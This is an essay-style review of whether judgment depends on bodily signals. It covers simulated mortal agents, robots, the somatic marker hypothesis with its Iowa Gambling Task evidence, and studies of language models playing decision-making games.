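Yoshida and Man's agents start over after one of them starves. Chen and Chen's *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an agent that can't start over, called the Embodied Mortal Agent. It begins with 350 units of health, which can only fall, and it dies when they run out. Damage gets worse as health declines, so the same event does nearly twice as much harm to an agent close to death as to a healthy one.

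In each encounter, a simulated partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can answer and ask for protection, answer and propose protection in exchange, refuse and ask for protection, or refuse silently. For a healthy agent, answering lowers its health by about 1.75 units, asking for protection without answering lowers it by 0.25, and silence doesn't lower it. The agent then suffers about four units of wear unless the partner protects it. Answering is therefore better than silence if the chance of protection is above about 44%.

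The agent starts with information about how its body wears out, but it has to learn how partners react. It stores the wording of each request, who made it, how the agent responded, and whether the partner protected the agent. It uses this history to choose the reply that should leave it with the most remaining life. The history is a consequence-record with at least a working version of all four features of the human one: the outcomes follow from the agent's own acts, they lengthen or shorten its existence, the stored links last, and those links affect its later replies.

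To test the record, Chen and Chen gave two groups of agents partners with opposite habits. One group's partners tended to protect an agent that answered a polite request with an appeal, or a businesslike request with an exchange. The other group's partners preferred the opposite replies. After 60 encounters, the two groups of agents favoured opposite replies to the same new questions from strangers. When the researchers mixed up which wording had gone with which outcome in the agents' histories, these preferences largely disappeared.

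The record helped the agents live slightly longer. Adult agents that distinguished between partners and wordings lasted about 5% to 6% longer than agents that treated them all alike. Knowing their own health also had a small effect on the agents' choices. When the researchers cut expected life from 50 rounds to one, the share of choices that changed was about five percentage points higher for agents that could take their health into account than for agents that couldn't.

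The most relevant experiment took 400 adult agents and continued each agent's life in three versions. In the first, damage accumulated as before. In the second, the program restored the agent's health after every round. In the third, the agent's health never changed. Agents in the second and third versions tried to maximize a separate score, which rose when a partner offered protection.

| Measure | Damage persists | Health restored each round | Health never changes |
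|---|---|---|---|
| Past outcomes still guide replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A suitable reply makes protection more likely | By about 30 points | By about 30 points | By about 30 points |
| That reply affects health in the same round | Yes | Yes | No |
| That reply affects health in the next round | Yes | No | No |

Some of this was certain in advance, because if a program restores an agent's health after every round, no reply can affect its health in the next one. The more informative result is that agents whose damage no longer lasted still used past outcomes to choose their replies, as did agents that suffered no damage at all. The record could therefore guide choices without lasting damage, although lasting damage made the record matter to how long the agent survived.

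All 400 agents had formed their records while damage was accumulating, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent that had never had a body would have learned. The researchers changed the agents' goal along with their bodies. The setting is also narrow, with scripted partners and four possible actions that a program turns into fixed sentences.

### Wear and need in current robots

A physical robot needs certain conditions to keep working, whether or not anyone programs it to maintain them. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* mentions energy, undamaged sensors, and motors at the right temperature. But a robot can have these needs without learning from them. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low because a programmer gave it that rule, and it may learn nothing from the times it runs out of power.

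Training in simulation can easily produce a robot with no history of damage to its own body. Developers often train many simulated copies at once, and a copy that falls over starts again undamaged. They may penalize movements that would strain the motors, so the finished robot moves gently without ever having strained one. If a knee later wears out, the control program can learn from this only if a sensor detects the wear and the developer lets the program keep learning.

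Chen and Chen classify robots that carry out tasks as having bodies but nothing at stake. Their example is SayCan, which chooses among a mobile robot's skills in response to a person's instructions. It dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence about the robots of 2026. They also mention control methods that reduce the build-up of fatigue damage in flexible structures. These methods can lengthen a structure's life without giving it a record of its own past choices.

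Yoshida and colleagues write that homeostatic reinforcement learning can operate in real-world systems, and cite a 2024 robot study. In August 2026, however, Chen and Chen still listed a physical version of their mortal agent, with some irreversible damage, as future work. Engineers can clearly build a robot that measures its own wear, but it is less clear how many current robots learn to choose differently as a result.

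### Whether a simulated need is a real need

Critics say a simulated need is only a variable with a label. If a programmer replaced the word "energy" with "score" throughout the worked example, the program would run as before, and nobody would say the agent was hungry. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, objects, much as Jaeger does, that the tasks designers give AI systems have no relevance for the systems themselves.

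Man and colleagues largely agree about the label "homeostatic". They object that earlier systems were given it for keeping "certain arbitrary values" within a range, although those values had no effect on how the system itself worked. They propose making the regulated variable affect how the system works. Yoshida and Man similarly call a body vulnerable if its condition affects its ability to maintain that condition, so that an agent finds it harder to maintain itself as its body deteriorates.

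By this standard, the energy in the worked example isn't a need, because it affects only the reward. In another of Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until its partner feeds it. A programmer could rename that variable too, but the agent still couldn't move. Defenders of simulated bodies can fairly say that hunger is a need in animals for the same reason. Glucose matters to an animal because of what happens when it runs out.

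The critics' other complaint is that the designer chooses the set points. The usual reply is that evolution set ours, but human body temperature could not have evolved to be 60 °C, because people would die. The designer of the worked example could change the set point from 10 to 50 and nothing would go wrong. Chen and Chen partly avoid this problem by calculating the drive from the agent's life expectancy at each level of health, so its values depend on how the agent's body wears out. But they also wrote the equations for the wear. The designer of a physical robot has less freedom, since nobody can decide that its arm will work with a flat battery. This is probably the best reason to prefer an artificial body to a simulated one.

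The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. In guiding choices, though, a simulated need seems more like a simulated calculator, which really does add, because the mortal agent really did choose its replies based on past outcomes. It is harder to say whether anything was bad for the agent. Chen and Chen saved each adult agent and continued its life several times from that point, so an agent that died in one version could live on in another. Nobody can do this with a person, and it makes the loss seem less final.

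Defenders who say that the causal role is enough for outcomes to matter must also accept that researchers have a reason not to simulate thousands of deaths, since each would be bad for the agent that dies. *Artificial consciousness* mentions a proposal to stop research on conscious machines until 2050 because such machines might suffer. Many researchers claim much less for their agents. *Probing for consciousness in machines* reports on agents that learn models of themselves and their world, along the lines of Damasio's theory, and calls the results "simulations or functional analogs" of conscious processes.

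Even a real need would give a machine a stake mainly in its own survival. The mortal agents answered only about 70% of requests, and each answer reduced their health. An adviser built the same way might give more weight to its battery than to the woman's savings. To make it give weight to her savings, a designer would have to tie its drive to her situation, as Yoshida and Man did with their hungry partners. A designer could add the same term to the reward of a system with no body.

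## Whether human judgment depends on signals from the body

Most arguments about AI and the body take Damasio's account of people for granted. If people don't need signals from their bodies to choose well, an AI system may lose nothing by not having them. Damasio's hypothesis is that people choose badly when past outcomes stop influencing them, and that this influence works through the body or the brain's picture of it. A critic of disembodied systems needs the second claim, because past outcomes could also influence a choice through a learned value estimate.

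### The Iowa experiments

In 1994, in their first study with the Iowa Gambling Task, Bechara and colleagues found that six patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing the losing decks. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, add that Elliot played the game several times and never learned, whereas healthy people improved when they played again. Elliot had a normal memory, so he presumably remembered losing.

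The skin conductance study that followed in 1996 had seven patients and about a dozen healthy players. It is the central evidence that the body plays a part in judgment, because only the healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck. But it shows only a correlation, in about 20 people, between sweating before bad decks and avoiding them, and some other process could have produced both.

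In their 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues tried to show that the bodily signal comes before knowledge. They regularly interrupted ten healthy players and six patients to ask what was going on in the game. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) reports that the healthy players had a hunch about the bad decks by about the 50th card and could explain it by about the 80th. Bechara and colleagues claimed that the players were already choosing better, and sweating more before choosing from the bad decks, when they still had no hunch to report. About 30% of the healthy players never managed to explain the game but still played normally, while half of the patients could explain it but kept choosing the bad decks.

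If these results are right, knowing which decks are bad is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing well. Elliot's life suggested much the same. But the argument depends on about three healthy players and three patients. Fernie and Tunney also point out that the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was never statistically significant in this experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

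Some later results from the laboratory fit the theory well. Patients with damage to the amygdala also played badly, but unlike the vmPFC patients, they didn't sweat even when they won or lost. One would expect this if the amygdala helps produce a bodily reaction to an outcome and the vmPFC later brings that reaction back.

### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the healthy players in Bechara and colleagues' 1997 study had known more than they said. Bechara and colleagues had asked them only to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. In 2004, Maia and McClelland asked 20 healthy players much more specific questions. They asked the players to rate each deck, estimate its average gain or loss, and say which deck they would choose if they could keep only one.

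Maia and McClelland found that players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, and that they reported this more reliably than they acted on it. Another 20 players, who heard only the original vague questions, played the same way, so the detailed questions hadn't taught people the game. If players know which decks are bad that early, that knowledge may be what makes them sweat. However, Maia and McClelland didn't measure sweating, so a bodily signal could still have come before the knowledge.

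Fernie and Tunney measured both. They had 32 people, mostly postgraduate students, play for real money, and asked half of them the vague questions and half the specific ones. The computer made the players wait for five seconds before each draw, while the researchers recorded their skin conductance. (It also played a man shouting "Yippee!" for every win and "Doh!" for every loss, which marked these events on the recording.)

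Twenty-seven of the players showed, after about 40 cards on average, that they knew enough to choose well. Before that point they had no reliable preference for the good decks, and after it they had a clear one. The five who never showed this knowledge kept choosing at close to chance. The players sweated no more before bad decks than before good ones, whether or not they had worked out which decks were good.

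An experiment with 32 people can easily miss a small difference between the decks, and the players' responses before drawing were very weak. Even so, the failure to find a difference is hard to reconcile with a bodily warning that comes before knowledge and is the main influence on players' choices. Before they showed any knowledge of the decks, the players who would later show it did sweat more after penalties from the bad decks than from the good ones, but that may only be because the bad decks' penalties were larger.

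These players' knowledge was also fairly crude. They rated nearly all the decks as bad, but A and B as worse than C and D, and most of their estimates of the average gain or loss were inaccurate. The deck learner similarly has a ranking of the decks but no tally of gains and losses. Dunn and colleagues point out that a conscious feeling that "this one is bad" could itself be an emotional judgment. The finding therefore counts against unconscious markers more than against markers in general.

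Verweij, Senior and colleagues (2015), who defend the somatic marker hypothesis, note in *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* that Damasio always allowed markers to be conscious and expected them to support reasoning, not replace it. Bechara and colleagues made a similar argument in their 2005 reply to Maia and McClelland, and added that knowledge alone can't explain why people who know which decks are bad in the Iowa gambling task sometimes choose them. Maia and McClelland answered that these players may be exploring, since nobody told them that a bad deck would stay bad.

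The reply accurately reflects what Damasio wrote, but it loses a valuable argument for somatic markers. A warning that comes before a person has any idea of the danger would be hard to explain without something like a somatic marker. If the feeling comes with the knowledge or after it, the knowledge alone might explain the person's judgment.

Studies of people with amnesia provide some evidence that conscious knowledge isn't always necessary. Fernie and Tunney cite a study in which amnesic patients learned to choose from the good decks, although they did not in another experiment with a longer delay between each choice and its outcome. People who have trouble remembering recent events can apparently still build up a record that guides their choices. But we can't conclude from this whether the record is bodily, because the deck learner has no memory of individual cards either.

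### Learning that a good deck has turned bad

The decks that lose in the long run are better for the first few cards, so a sensible player starts by preferring them and later has to switch away from them. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) are bad at it even in simple tasks.

In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested whether this explained the patients' losses. When they rearranged the opening cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage, the patients played as well as healthy people. For the deck learner, a $1,250 penalty on the first card would immediately put the estimate for deck B at −115, leaving no good impression to unlearn.

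When the cards were in a different order, past losses guided the patients well. This may be the most damaging result for Damasio's view that they choose badly because past losses no longer mark an option as bad. It suggests that the patients can build up a record of consequences but have difficulty revising it. That could also explain some of Elliot's troubles, since bad business partners often look good at first.

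Bechara and colleagues reply that a person who stops choosing a deck needs some kind of stop signal, which could be a somatic marker. They add that a simple failure to reverse doesn't explain why half of the patients in the 1997 study understood the game and still chose badly. Dunn and colleagues answer that some accounts of reversal learning allow for this, because they have separate systems controlling what people say and what they choose. They also cite evidence that reversal learning doesn't require an intact amygdala, which would be odd if reversal learning depended on emotion.

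Other evidence suggests that the game involves more than reversal learning. Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, describe a study in which people with schizophrenia played the first 100 cards as well as healthy people. The researchers then made three changes to which decks were good, and the patients with the most severe negative symptoms, such as loss of motivation, fell to about chance. If they could learn the original game despite poor reversal learning, that deficit may not be enough to explain why vmPFC patients fail at it.

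The patients may also not care enough about losing. The Iowa laboratory itself reported apathy in people with vmPFC damage, and their weak reactions to disturbing pictures grew stronger when researchers told them to look carefully. Apathy could explain both the bad choices and the lack of sweating beforehand. This explanation would also fit Haugeland's view that people learn from their mistakes because they care about them, and it would not require the caring to be bodily.

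A patient known as RMB poses a different problem for Damasio. RMB had frontal damage that included part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and did badly at the card game. But RMB had normal feelings and bodily reactions when looking at emotional pictures, so the damage had not caused a general loss of emotion.

Losing the influence of past outcomes can also be an advantage. In a 2005 study using an investment game, patients with vmPFC damage did better than healthy people because earlier gains and losses affected their decisions less. A person who has just lost money on a good bet should usually take the same bet again, and a bad feeling about it makes that harder. Practical judgment requires some sense of whether a past loss was a lesson or only bad luck, and a marker alone doesn't provide that.

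### A test with changing payoffs

Wright and Rakow built a simpler game to find out whether bodily signals help people notice that a good option has turned bad. Players chose repeatedly between two "money machines", each of which paid 10 points or took 10 away. The first machine always had a 50% chance of paying out. The second had a 70% chance for the first 40 rounds and then, without warning, only a 30% chance. On average, players who chose the second machine gained 4 points a round before the change and lost 4 a round after it, while those who chose the first broke even.

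If Damasio is right, players should begin to sweat before choosing the changing machine once it has turned bad, and the sweating should help them stop choosing it. Thirty-six people played 100 rounds. In a second study, another 36 played 200 rounds, with switches after rounds 40 and 120.

The players reliably chose the better machine before any change in the payoffs. They adapted to changes, but then chose the better machine less often. Sweating before a choice did not reliably predict good choices in either study. In the first study but not the second, the players sweated more after losses than after wins, and more when the machine they had rejected paid out, which may reflect regret.

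The game was a fair test of somatic markers, since it required the kind of learning that the vmPFC patients find difficult. But it differed from the card game in ways that could have made markers less useful. The players saw what both machines paid in every round, and half of them had a running summary of past results. Wins and losses were the same size, so no loss was especially upsetting. Wright and Rakow recommend much larger samples and a wider variety of tasks, which seems right given how small any effect is likely to be.

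### How much sweating predicts

*Sweating the small stuff*, a meta-analysis by Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), pooled 15 studies with 1,147 healthy players. Those who sweated more before drawing a card tended to choose the good decks more often. The correlation was 0.22, where 1 would mean that sweating predicted performance perfectly. Sweating can therefore account for about 5% of the differences in performance (0.22 squared).

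The theory predicts more specifically that people will sweat more before choosing from bad decks than from good ones. The second analysis tested this with eight studies and 678 players, and found a correlation of only 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Two experiments with 12 people each found very strong effects of 0.73 and 0.77, while the largest study, with 445 people, found 0.09. Small studies are more likely to get published if their results are striking, and Simonovic and colleagues found signs that this had happened here. By their calculation, adding about 26 unpublished studies with no effect would make the result statistically insignificant.

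Even when players do sweat, it isn't clear what the sweating means. In the original game, the bad decks also have the larger wins and losses. When researchers in 2002 gave the larger wins and losses to the good decks, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks and still preferred them. This suggests that people sweat when a lot of money is at stake, whether or not the choice is wise. Damasio and colleagues replied that markers can signal good outcomes too, or that the players may have felt a danger signal and overruled it. Either could be true, but if the theory can explain more sweating before both bad decks and good ones, neither result supports it much.

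Some people learn the game without sweating more before bad decks. In a 2004 experiment with 96 students and a modified version of the game, only the best third of the players showed this response, but the middle third also learned to choose well. The timing of the response is also uncertain, because skin conductance changes slowly. Monkeys playing a similar game showed the response after they had chosen, while they waited for their reward. If the same happens in people, the response may reflect suspense about the result rather than a warning about the choice.

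Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, argue that most of this research has asked the wrong question. Damasio's theory is about what happens within a person from one choice to the next, but researchers usually average each player's sweating over all 100 cards and then compare players. People who concentrate on a task tend to sweat more, so a comparison of players might show only that attentive people do better. (This worry may not apply fully to the correlation of 0.22. Simonovic and colleagues write that 14 of the 15 studies used the difference between a player's sweating before bad and good decks, and concentration should raise both.)

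Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues reanalysed 4,900 draws by 49 people who had played the standard game as the control group in an earlier experiment. The original researchers had found no link between sweating and choices in this group, though sweating had predicted bad choices in roughly the last 60 draws in a group that played a modified version. The reanalysis separated each player's average level of sweating from the rises and falls around it. The averages predicted nothing reliably, but when players sweated more than their own average, their next card was more likely to come from a bad deck. At the start of the game, a rise of one standard deviation increased the odds by 14%, which would raise the chance of a bad deck from about 55% to about 58%.

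This looks like the opposite of what a warning should do. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the signal registers danger early in the game, before it has much influence, and later steers people towards the safe decks. The effect did seem to fade after about 30 cards, but the change over the course of the game was not statistically significant, and the results don't show that sweating made anyone choose more safely later on.

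However, the method is biased against Damasio's hypothesis. Researchers label each skin response with the deck the player finally chose, although the player may have considered all four. If a player reaches for deck B, feels uneasy and takes a card from deck C instead, the response is recorded as sweating before a good deck. A marker that steered players away from bad decks would therefore reduce the measured difference between the decks, so the weak skin conductance results are less damaging to the hypothesis than they appear.

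The card game may also be a poor measure of judgment. Around 20% of healthy adults choose badly in it, though they presumably make adequate decisions in daily life. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) cites a review in which 13 of 17 studies found that healthy people chose deck B as often as deck D, so many players seem to care more about how often they lose than about how much. It also reports that a simple rule, which stays with a deck after a win and leaves it after a loss, predicted choices better than one model that also learns from earlier outcomes. A player who follows that rule needs no history of consequences beyond the last card.

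### People with less feedback from the body

A more direct test of the hypothesis is to study people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. If judgment depends on that information, these people should make worse choices. Dunn and colleagues describe studies of three conditions that reduce it.

| Condition | Missing or weaker signals | Signals that remain | Play compared with healthy people |
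|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury in the neck | Feeling from the body below the injury | The face, hormones, and nerves outside the spinal cord | No worse |
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic changes, such as those in heart rate and sweating | Muscles and skin sensation | Better |
| Peripheral neuropathy | Some of what the nerves report to the brain | The rest of what they report | Slightly worse |

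In 2001, North and O'Carroll tested people whose spinal cords had been injured at the sixth vertebra of the neck, high enough to cut off feeling from most of the body. Some studies have found that spinal injuries can make emotions feel less intense, but others have not. The injured people still did as well as healthy people on a gambling task. North and O'Carroll suggested that hormones and the muscles of the face may matter more to decisions than signals that travel through the spinal cord.

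Stronger evidence against the somatic marker hypothesis comes from people with pure autonomic failure. The nerves that control their heart, blood vessels and sweat glands don't work properly, so their bodies don't react in the usual way to a threat or a loss. Heims and colleagues tested six people with the condition in 2004. Such a small sample could have missed a deficit, but these six chose from the good decks significantly more often than healthy people did. They played very well even though the response that the Iowa laboratory had taken as the sign of a somatic marker was presumably weak or absent.

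Heims and colleagues didn't think they had disproved the hypothesis, because these patients still received signals from their muscles. But a racing heart and a tight stomach are central to Damasio's description of a marker, and it would be surprising if tense muscles could fully replace them.

The evidence that judgment depends on signals from the body is weaker. Bechara and colleagues reported that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals reaching the brain, played slightly worse than healthy people, as the hypothesis predicts. But when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review, this result had appeared only in conference abstracts, without peer review.

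Another experiment strengthened a bodily signal instead. The vagus nerve carries information from organs such as the heart and gut to the brain, and some people with epilepsy have a device that stimulates it. Researchers had these patients play the card game once with the device secretly on and once with it off. With stimulation, they began by choosing from the bad decks and moved to the good ones, while without it they started well and got worse. The vagus nerve may therefore influence learning, but overall the patients did about as well with the device on as with it off.

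People with congenital insensitivity to pain differ from all these patients because they have lacked one kind of bodily signal since birth. They can usually feel touch but not pain, and as children many of them bite their tongues, burn their hands or walk on broken bones. Their parents' warnings don't fully replace what other children learn from pain. This is good evidence that people need bodily signals to learn to protect their bodies, but much weaker evidence that they need them to make judgments about loans or friendships. The condition isn't known for making people reckless with money, and those who have it can generally still feel a racing heart or a knot in the stomach, the kinds of feeling that Damasio's markers use.

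### How the as-if loop rescues the hypothesis

Damasio can accept most of these results because his theory includes an as-if body loop, which lets the brain represent a bodily change that isn't happening. Suppose a woman lost her savings to a charming acquaintance, felt sick about it, and injured her spinal cord years later. When someone else asks her for a loan, her brain may still be able to represent the old feeling, even if it no longer receives those signals from her stomach.

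People with spinal injuries may also rely more on the as-if loop as the years pass. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a deficit might have appeared if researchers had tested the patients soon after their injuries. They also propose brain imaging to check whether the loop is active in patients who play well. Until someone does this, the loop is only a possible explanation for their good results.

In another conference abstract from Iowa, 12 people with damage to the right insula and somatosensory cortex, regions that map the state of the body, preferred the losing decks, but six people with similar damage on the left did not. These patients' bodies could still react, so the result would add some support to the view that judgment depends on how the brain represents the body. But the study was small, and damage of this kind can affect other abilities too.

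Brain scans of 15 people with pure autonomic failure cast some doubt on even this explanation. They showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, another region involved in representing the body. Long-standing autonomic failure may therefore weaken parts of the as-if loop as well as the body loop. If both loops were weaker in the six people who played the card game, they should have played worse than healthy people, but they played better. However, the scans don't show that the as-if loop had stopped working.

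### A hypothesis that is hard to refute

With two loops available, almost any result can fit the theory. If people with less bodily feedback choose badly, the body loop must have mattered. If they choose well, the as-if loop or some remaining signal must have taken over. Dunn and colleagues think it virtually impossible to find a case in which no signals arrive from the body and the as-if loop doesn't work either. (Anybody in that condition would have more serious problems than a card game.)

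The hypothesis is also flexible in other ways, because a marker can be conscious or unconscious, can mark an option as good or bad, and can be a signal that nobody measured. Damasio had reasons for allowing each possibility from the start, and human emotion may be that varied. But each possibility leaves fewer results that would count against the hypothesis. Even Verweij and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, want a more specific version that researchers could test.

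In 2004 Bechara proposed a more specific version, in which people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. This version can be tested. The card game is uncertain, at least until players have worked it out, so people with pure autonomic failure should have had trouble with it early on. They did well, which counts against this version unless their remaining bodily signals were enough. Dunn and colleagues also note that Bechara's proposal doesn't explain why certainty should decide which loop a person uses.

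A weaker version of the hypothesis leaves out the body and claims only that past outcomes leave valuations that bias later choices. This is very likely true, and the patients, the amnesic players and ordinary learning all support it to some degree. But the deck learner works the same way, so this version gives no reason to think that an AI system needs a body.

The as-if loop creates a similar problem for anyone who cites Damasio's work as an argument against AI. The more the hypothesis relies on the loop to explain contrary evidence, the smaller the body's role when someone makes a decision.

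A critic can still argue that a body was necessary earlier, while the brain was learning what a real body does. These studies can't settle the matter, because most of the people with spinal injuries or autonomic failure had years of ordinary bodily feedback before their condition began, and all of them still had some. Their results show how well people can do after losing some of the feedback they learned from, but not how much someone could learn without ever having had any.

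Two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months provide somewhat more direct evidence on that question. Like Elliot, they made bad decisions despite otherwise normal intelligence, but they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, as if they had never learned what he still knew after his operation. An early injury to the part of the brain that links situations with feelings may therefore prevent people from acquiring practical knowledge, although this evidence comes from only two cases.

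This is a reason to think it matters how a record was built up, but the two adults had grown up with normal bodies, and their injuries were in the brain. Their difficulties suggest that a child needs a working link between situations and outcomes. They don't show that the outcomes have to be bodily. No human being grows up without any signals from the body, so studies of people can't show what a system that never had them can learn.

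## Whether language models let past outcomes guide their choices

Unlike people, language models learn without signals from a body. Several groups of researchers have given them the Iowa Gambling Task to see how they handle gains and losses. A model's weights stay fixed during the game, so any record of past cards has to be in the text it reads. The researchers usually supply that record by listing earlier choices and their results before each new choice. A good score therefore shows that a model can use a record of outcomes when it is given one. Agents that run for weeks or months provide better evidence on whether a model would keep such a record by itself.

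### Students and models at the card game

*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,763 Chinese undergraduates with three language models, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview. Each model played 48 games in its ordinary way and 48 reasoning step by step. The game is famous, so a model may have read that A and B are the bad decks. To stop the models from using this knowledge, the researchers gave the decks random three-letter names and varied which name went with which deck.

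The researchers left out some of the models' games, including those that GLM-4-Flash played without step-by-step reasoning, because the model repeated itself and didn't adapt to its results. Excluding them makes sense for studying how models learn, but it removes the games that past losses influenced least, which look most like those of the vmPFC patients.

DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview finished the remaining games with significantly more money than the students as a whole. They did about as well as the 48 most successful students, whom the researchers treated as experts. This is a demanding comparison, because students who finish in the top 3% at a card game have probably been lucky as well as skilful.

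Zhang and colleagues then fitted a set of learning equations to each player's choices. The language models responded more accurately to the size of gains and losses than the average student did, and chose more consistently. The students, including the experts, were better at retaining past outcomes from one choice to the next. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because people have emotional systems, such as somatic markers, that language models lack.

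### How long a loss goes on counting

Nobody can observe directly how well a player carries outcomes forward, so researchers infer it from the choices. In equations of this type, each deck has a value, E, which fades by the same proportion after every round. Drawing from the deck adds the value of the new result, u:

E ← A × E + u

The retention rate, A, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one card lowers a deck's value by 100 and the player then avoids that deck for ten rounds. If A is 0.9, about 35 of the 100 points are left. If A is 0.7, only about three are left. Researchers look for the value of A that best predicts what the player actually did. (The deck learner doesn't forget in this way, because its estimate for a deck stays the same until it draws from that deck again.)

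Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, used a similar measure and got the opposite result. They had 120 people and five language models play 80 rounds of a version with different payoffs and treasure chests instead of decks. All five models scored higher than the people. In the last ten rounds, people chose a good chest 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models at least 95% each.

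| Player | Average retention rate | Share of a loss left after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 21% |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 88% |

The models' reactions to losses were also closer to proportional to the size of the loss than people's were. In these equations, the effect of a result is its size raised to a power, which averaged 0.32 for people and 0.95 for GPT-4o. A penalty of 1,250 points is 12.5 times as large as one of 100, but it counts only about 2.2 times as much at the people's average and about 11 times as much at GPT-4o's. A player who reacts little more to a large penalty than to a small one will tend to like a deck with rare, very large penalties, such as deck B, which many healthy people do like.

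These two studies disagree about whether people or models are better at using past outcomes in later choices, so neither is good grounds for concluding that lacking a body makes the effect of a loss fade faster. The difference may come from the methods. Li and colleagues listed every earlier choice, reward and penalty in each prompt, so a model could add up the results for each chest. The people saw the result of each round and their running total.

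The equations also differ. Zhang and colleagues' equations include a separate term for exploration, which lets a player try a deck for reasons other than its value. Li and colleagues' equations have no such term, so if someone went back to a bad chest out of curiosity, that choice may have been counted as a sign of forgetting the last loss.

### Whether missing markers explain the results

Some evidence links difficulty in carrying past outcomes forward to the brain region that Damasio studied, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Zhang and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Guy Hochman, Eldad Yechiam and Bechara, who fitted learning equations to the choices of patients with prefrontal damage. Recent cards influenced patients more when the damage reached the back of the vmPFC, and this effect was stronger in patients with larger lesions.

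But vmPFC patients lose money at this game, and the models in Zhang and colleagues' study earned more than most people do. If the models had a similar fault, it reduced their winnings very little. A player who settles on deck D keeps getting new evidence that D is good, so even an estimate that fades quickly can support good choices. We can't tell from the students' choices whether a bodily feeling or ordinary memory made their past losses affect later choices.

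Another of Li and colleagues' experiments gives more support to the view that human judgment depends on having a body. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a coin hidden in one of them. They bet between 5% and 95% of their points on the colour of the box with the coin. People bet cautiously when six boxes were one colour and four the other, and raised their bets as the odds improved. The language models changed their bets much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds.

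In 2008, Luke Clark, Bechara and colleagues found that patients with damage to the insula, a brain region that helps map the state of the body, failed to adjust their bets. One could argue that a language model bets like these patients because it has no body to map.

However, always betting the maximum on the more common colour gives the highest expected number of points. The instructions were to maximize points, so the two models that bet heavily may have followed them more literally than people did. The players could also see the odds, so the game provides little evidence of how anyone uses past outcomes.

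Li and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, on which Elliot did well, to test whether models could stop doing what used to work. Four of the five models beat the people, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. Most of the models' mistakes came from sticking with an old rule, while people made more random mistakes. Even a perfect player must make a mistake by following the old rule whenever the rule changes without warning, so a player who makes hardly any random mistakes will be left mainly with these unavoidable ones. The models' pattern of mistakes therefore doesn't show that they share the patients' trouble with reversal learning, though it looks similar.

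The models in both studies are now old. Zhang and colleagues used models from 2024, and the newest model in Li and colleagues' study is from April 2025. The results are still good evidence that a system without a body can learn which decks are bad, but they are much weaker evidence about any limit on what language models can do, because newer models may be more capable.

### Histories, calculations and moods

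More recently, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested a wider range of models on a different task. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, they gave 20 language models a series of risky choices, stating the possible outcomes in some cases and showing a history of past results in others. This resembles the experiment in which Hertwig and colleagues let students either read about a gamble or try it out.

The models fell into two groups. Those trained to reason came fairly close to maximizing their expected payoff and behaved much the same whether they read a description or a history. Conversational models chose quite differently in the two cases. The order of the options and a change of wording from gains to losses also affected their choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compares pairs of open models and concludes that training in mathematical reasoning is a key reason for the difference between the groups.

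This suggests that reasoning models use a list of past outcomes as data for a calculation. In a card game, that is a better method than a hunch. It would be less useful to the woman deciding about a second loan. She may have only three or four relevant experiences, and the hard part is judging how much the new man resembles the earlier one. Averaging numbers won't settle that, though a model can reason about it too.

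If models mostly calculate, we might expect mood not to affect their choices. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They had four fairly small open models write a short scene that would make someone happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task with the scene still in their input.

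In people, a good mood can speed up learning early in the game. The scenes had no reliable effect on the language models on average, but anger changed how some of them played. After choosing badly in the first 20 rounds, GPT-oss-20b tended to do worse in the next 20 if it had begun with an angry scene than if it had begun with a neutral start. In one version of the experiment, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier but made GPT-oss-20b settle later. Neither change in timing consistently made later choices better or worse.

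This is not strong evidence against something like somatic markers in language models. The scenes were unrelated to the decks, whereas a marker is linked to a particular option. A model's emotion vectors also mostly track what matters for the next few words, so by the twentieth card an imagined quarrel may no longer matter much.

### A language model joined to a deck learner

An engineer could also leave the learning to a separate component. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BioLLMAgent* to simulate how people with and without addictions play the card game.

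One part of their agent is a learner much like the deck learner, but with separate learning rates for gains and losses. It also tracks how often each deck wins and tends to repeat recent choices. The researchers set its learning rates by fitting it to the choices of 350 real players, including users of heroin and amphetamines.

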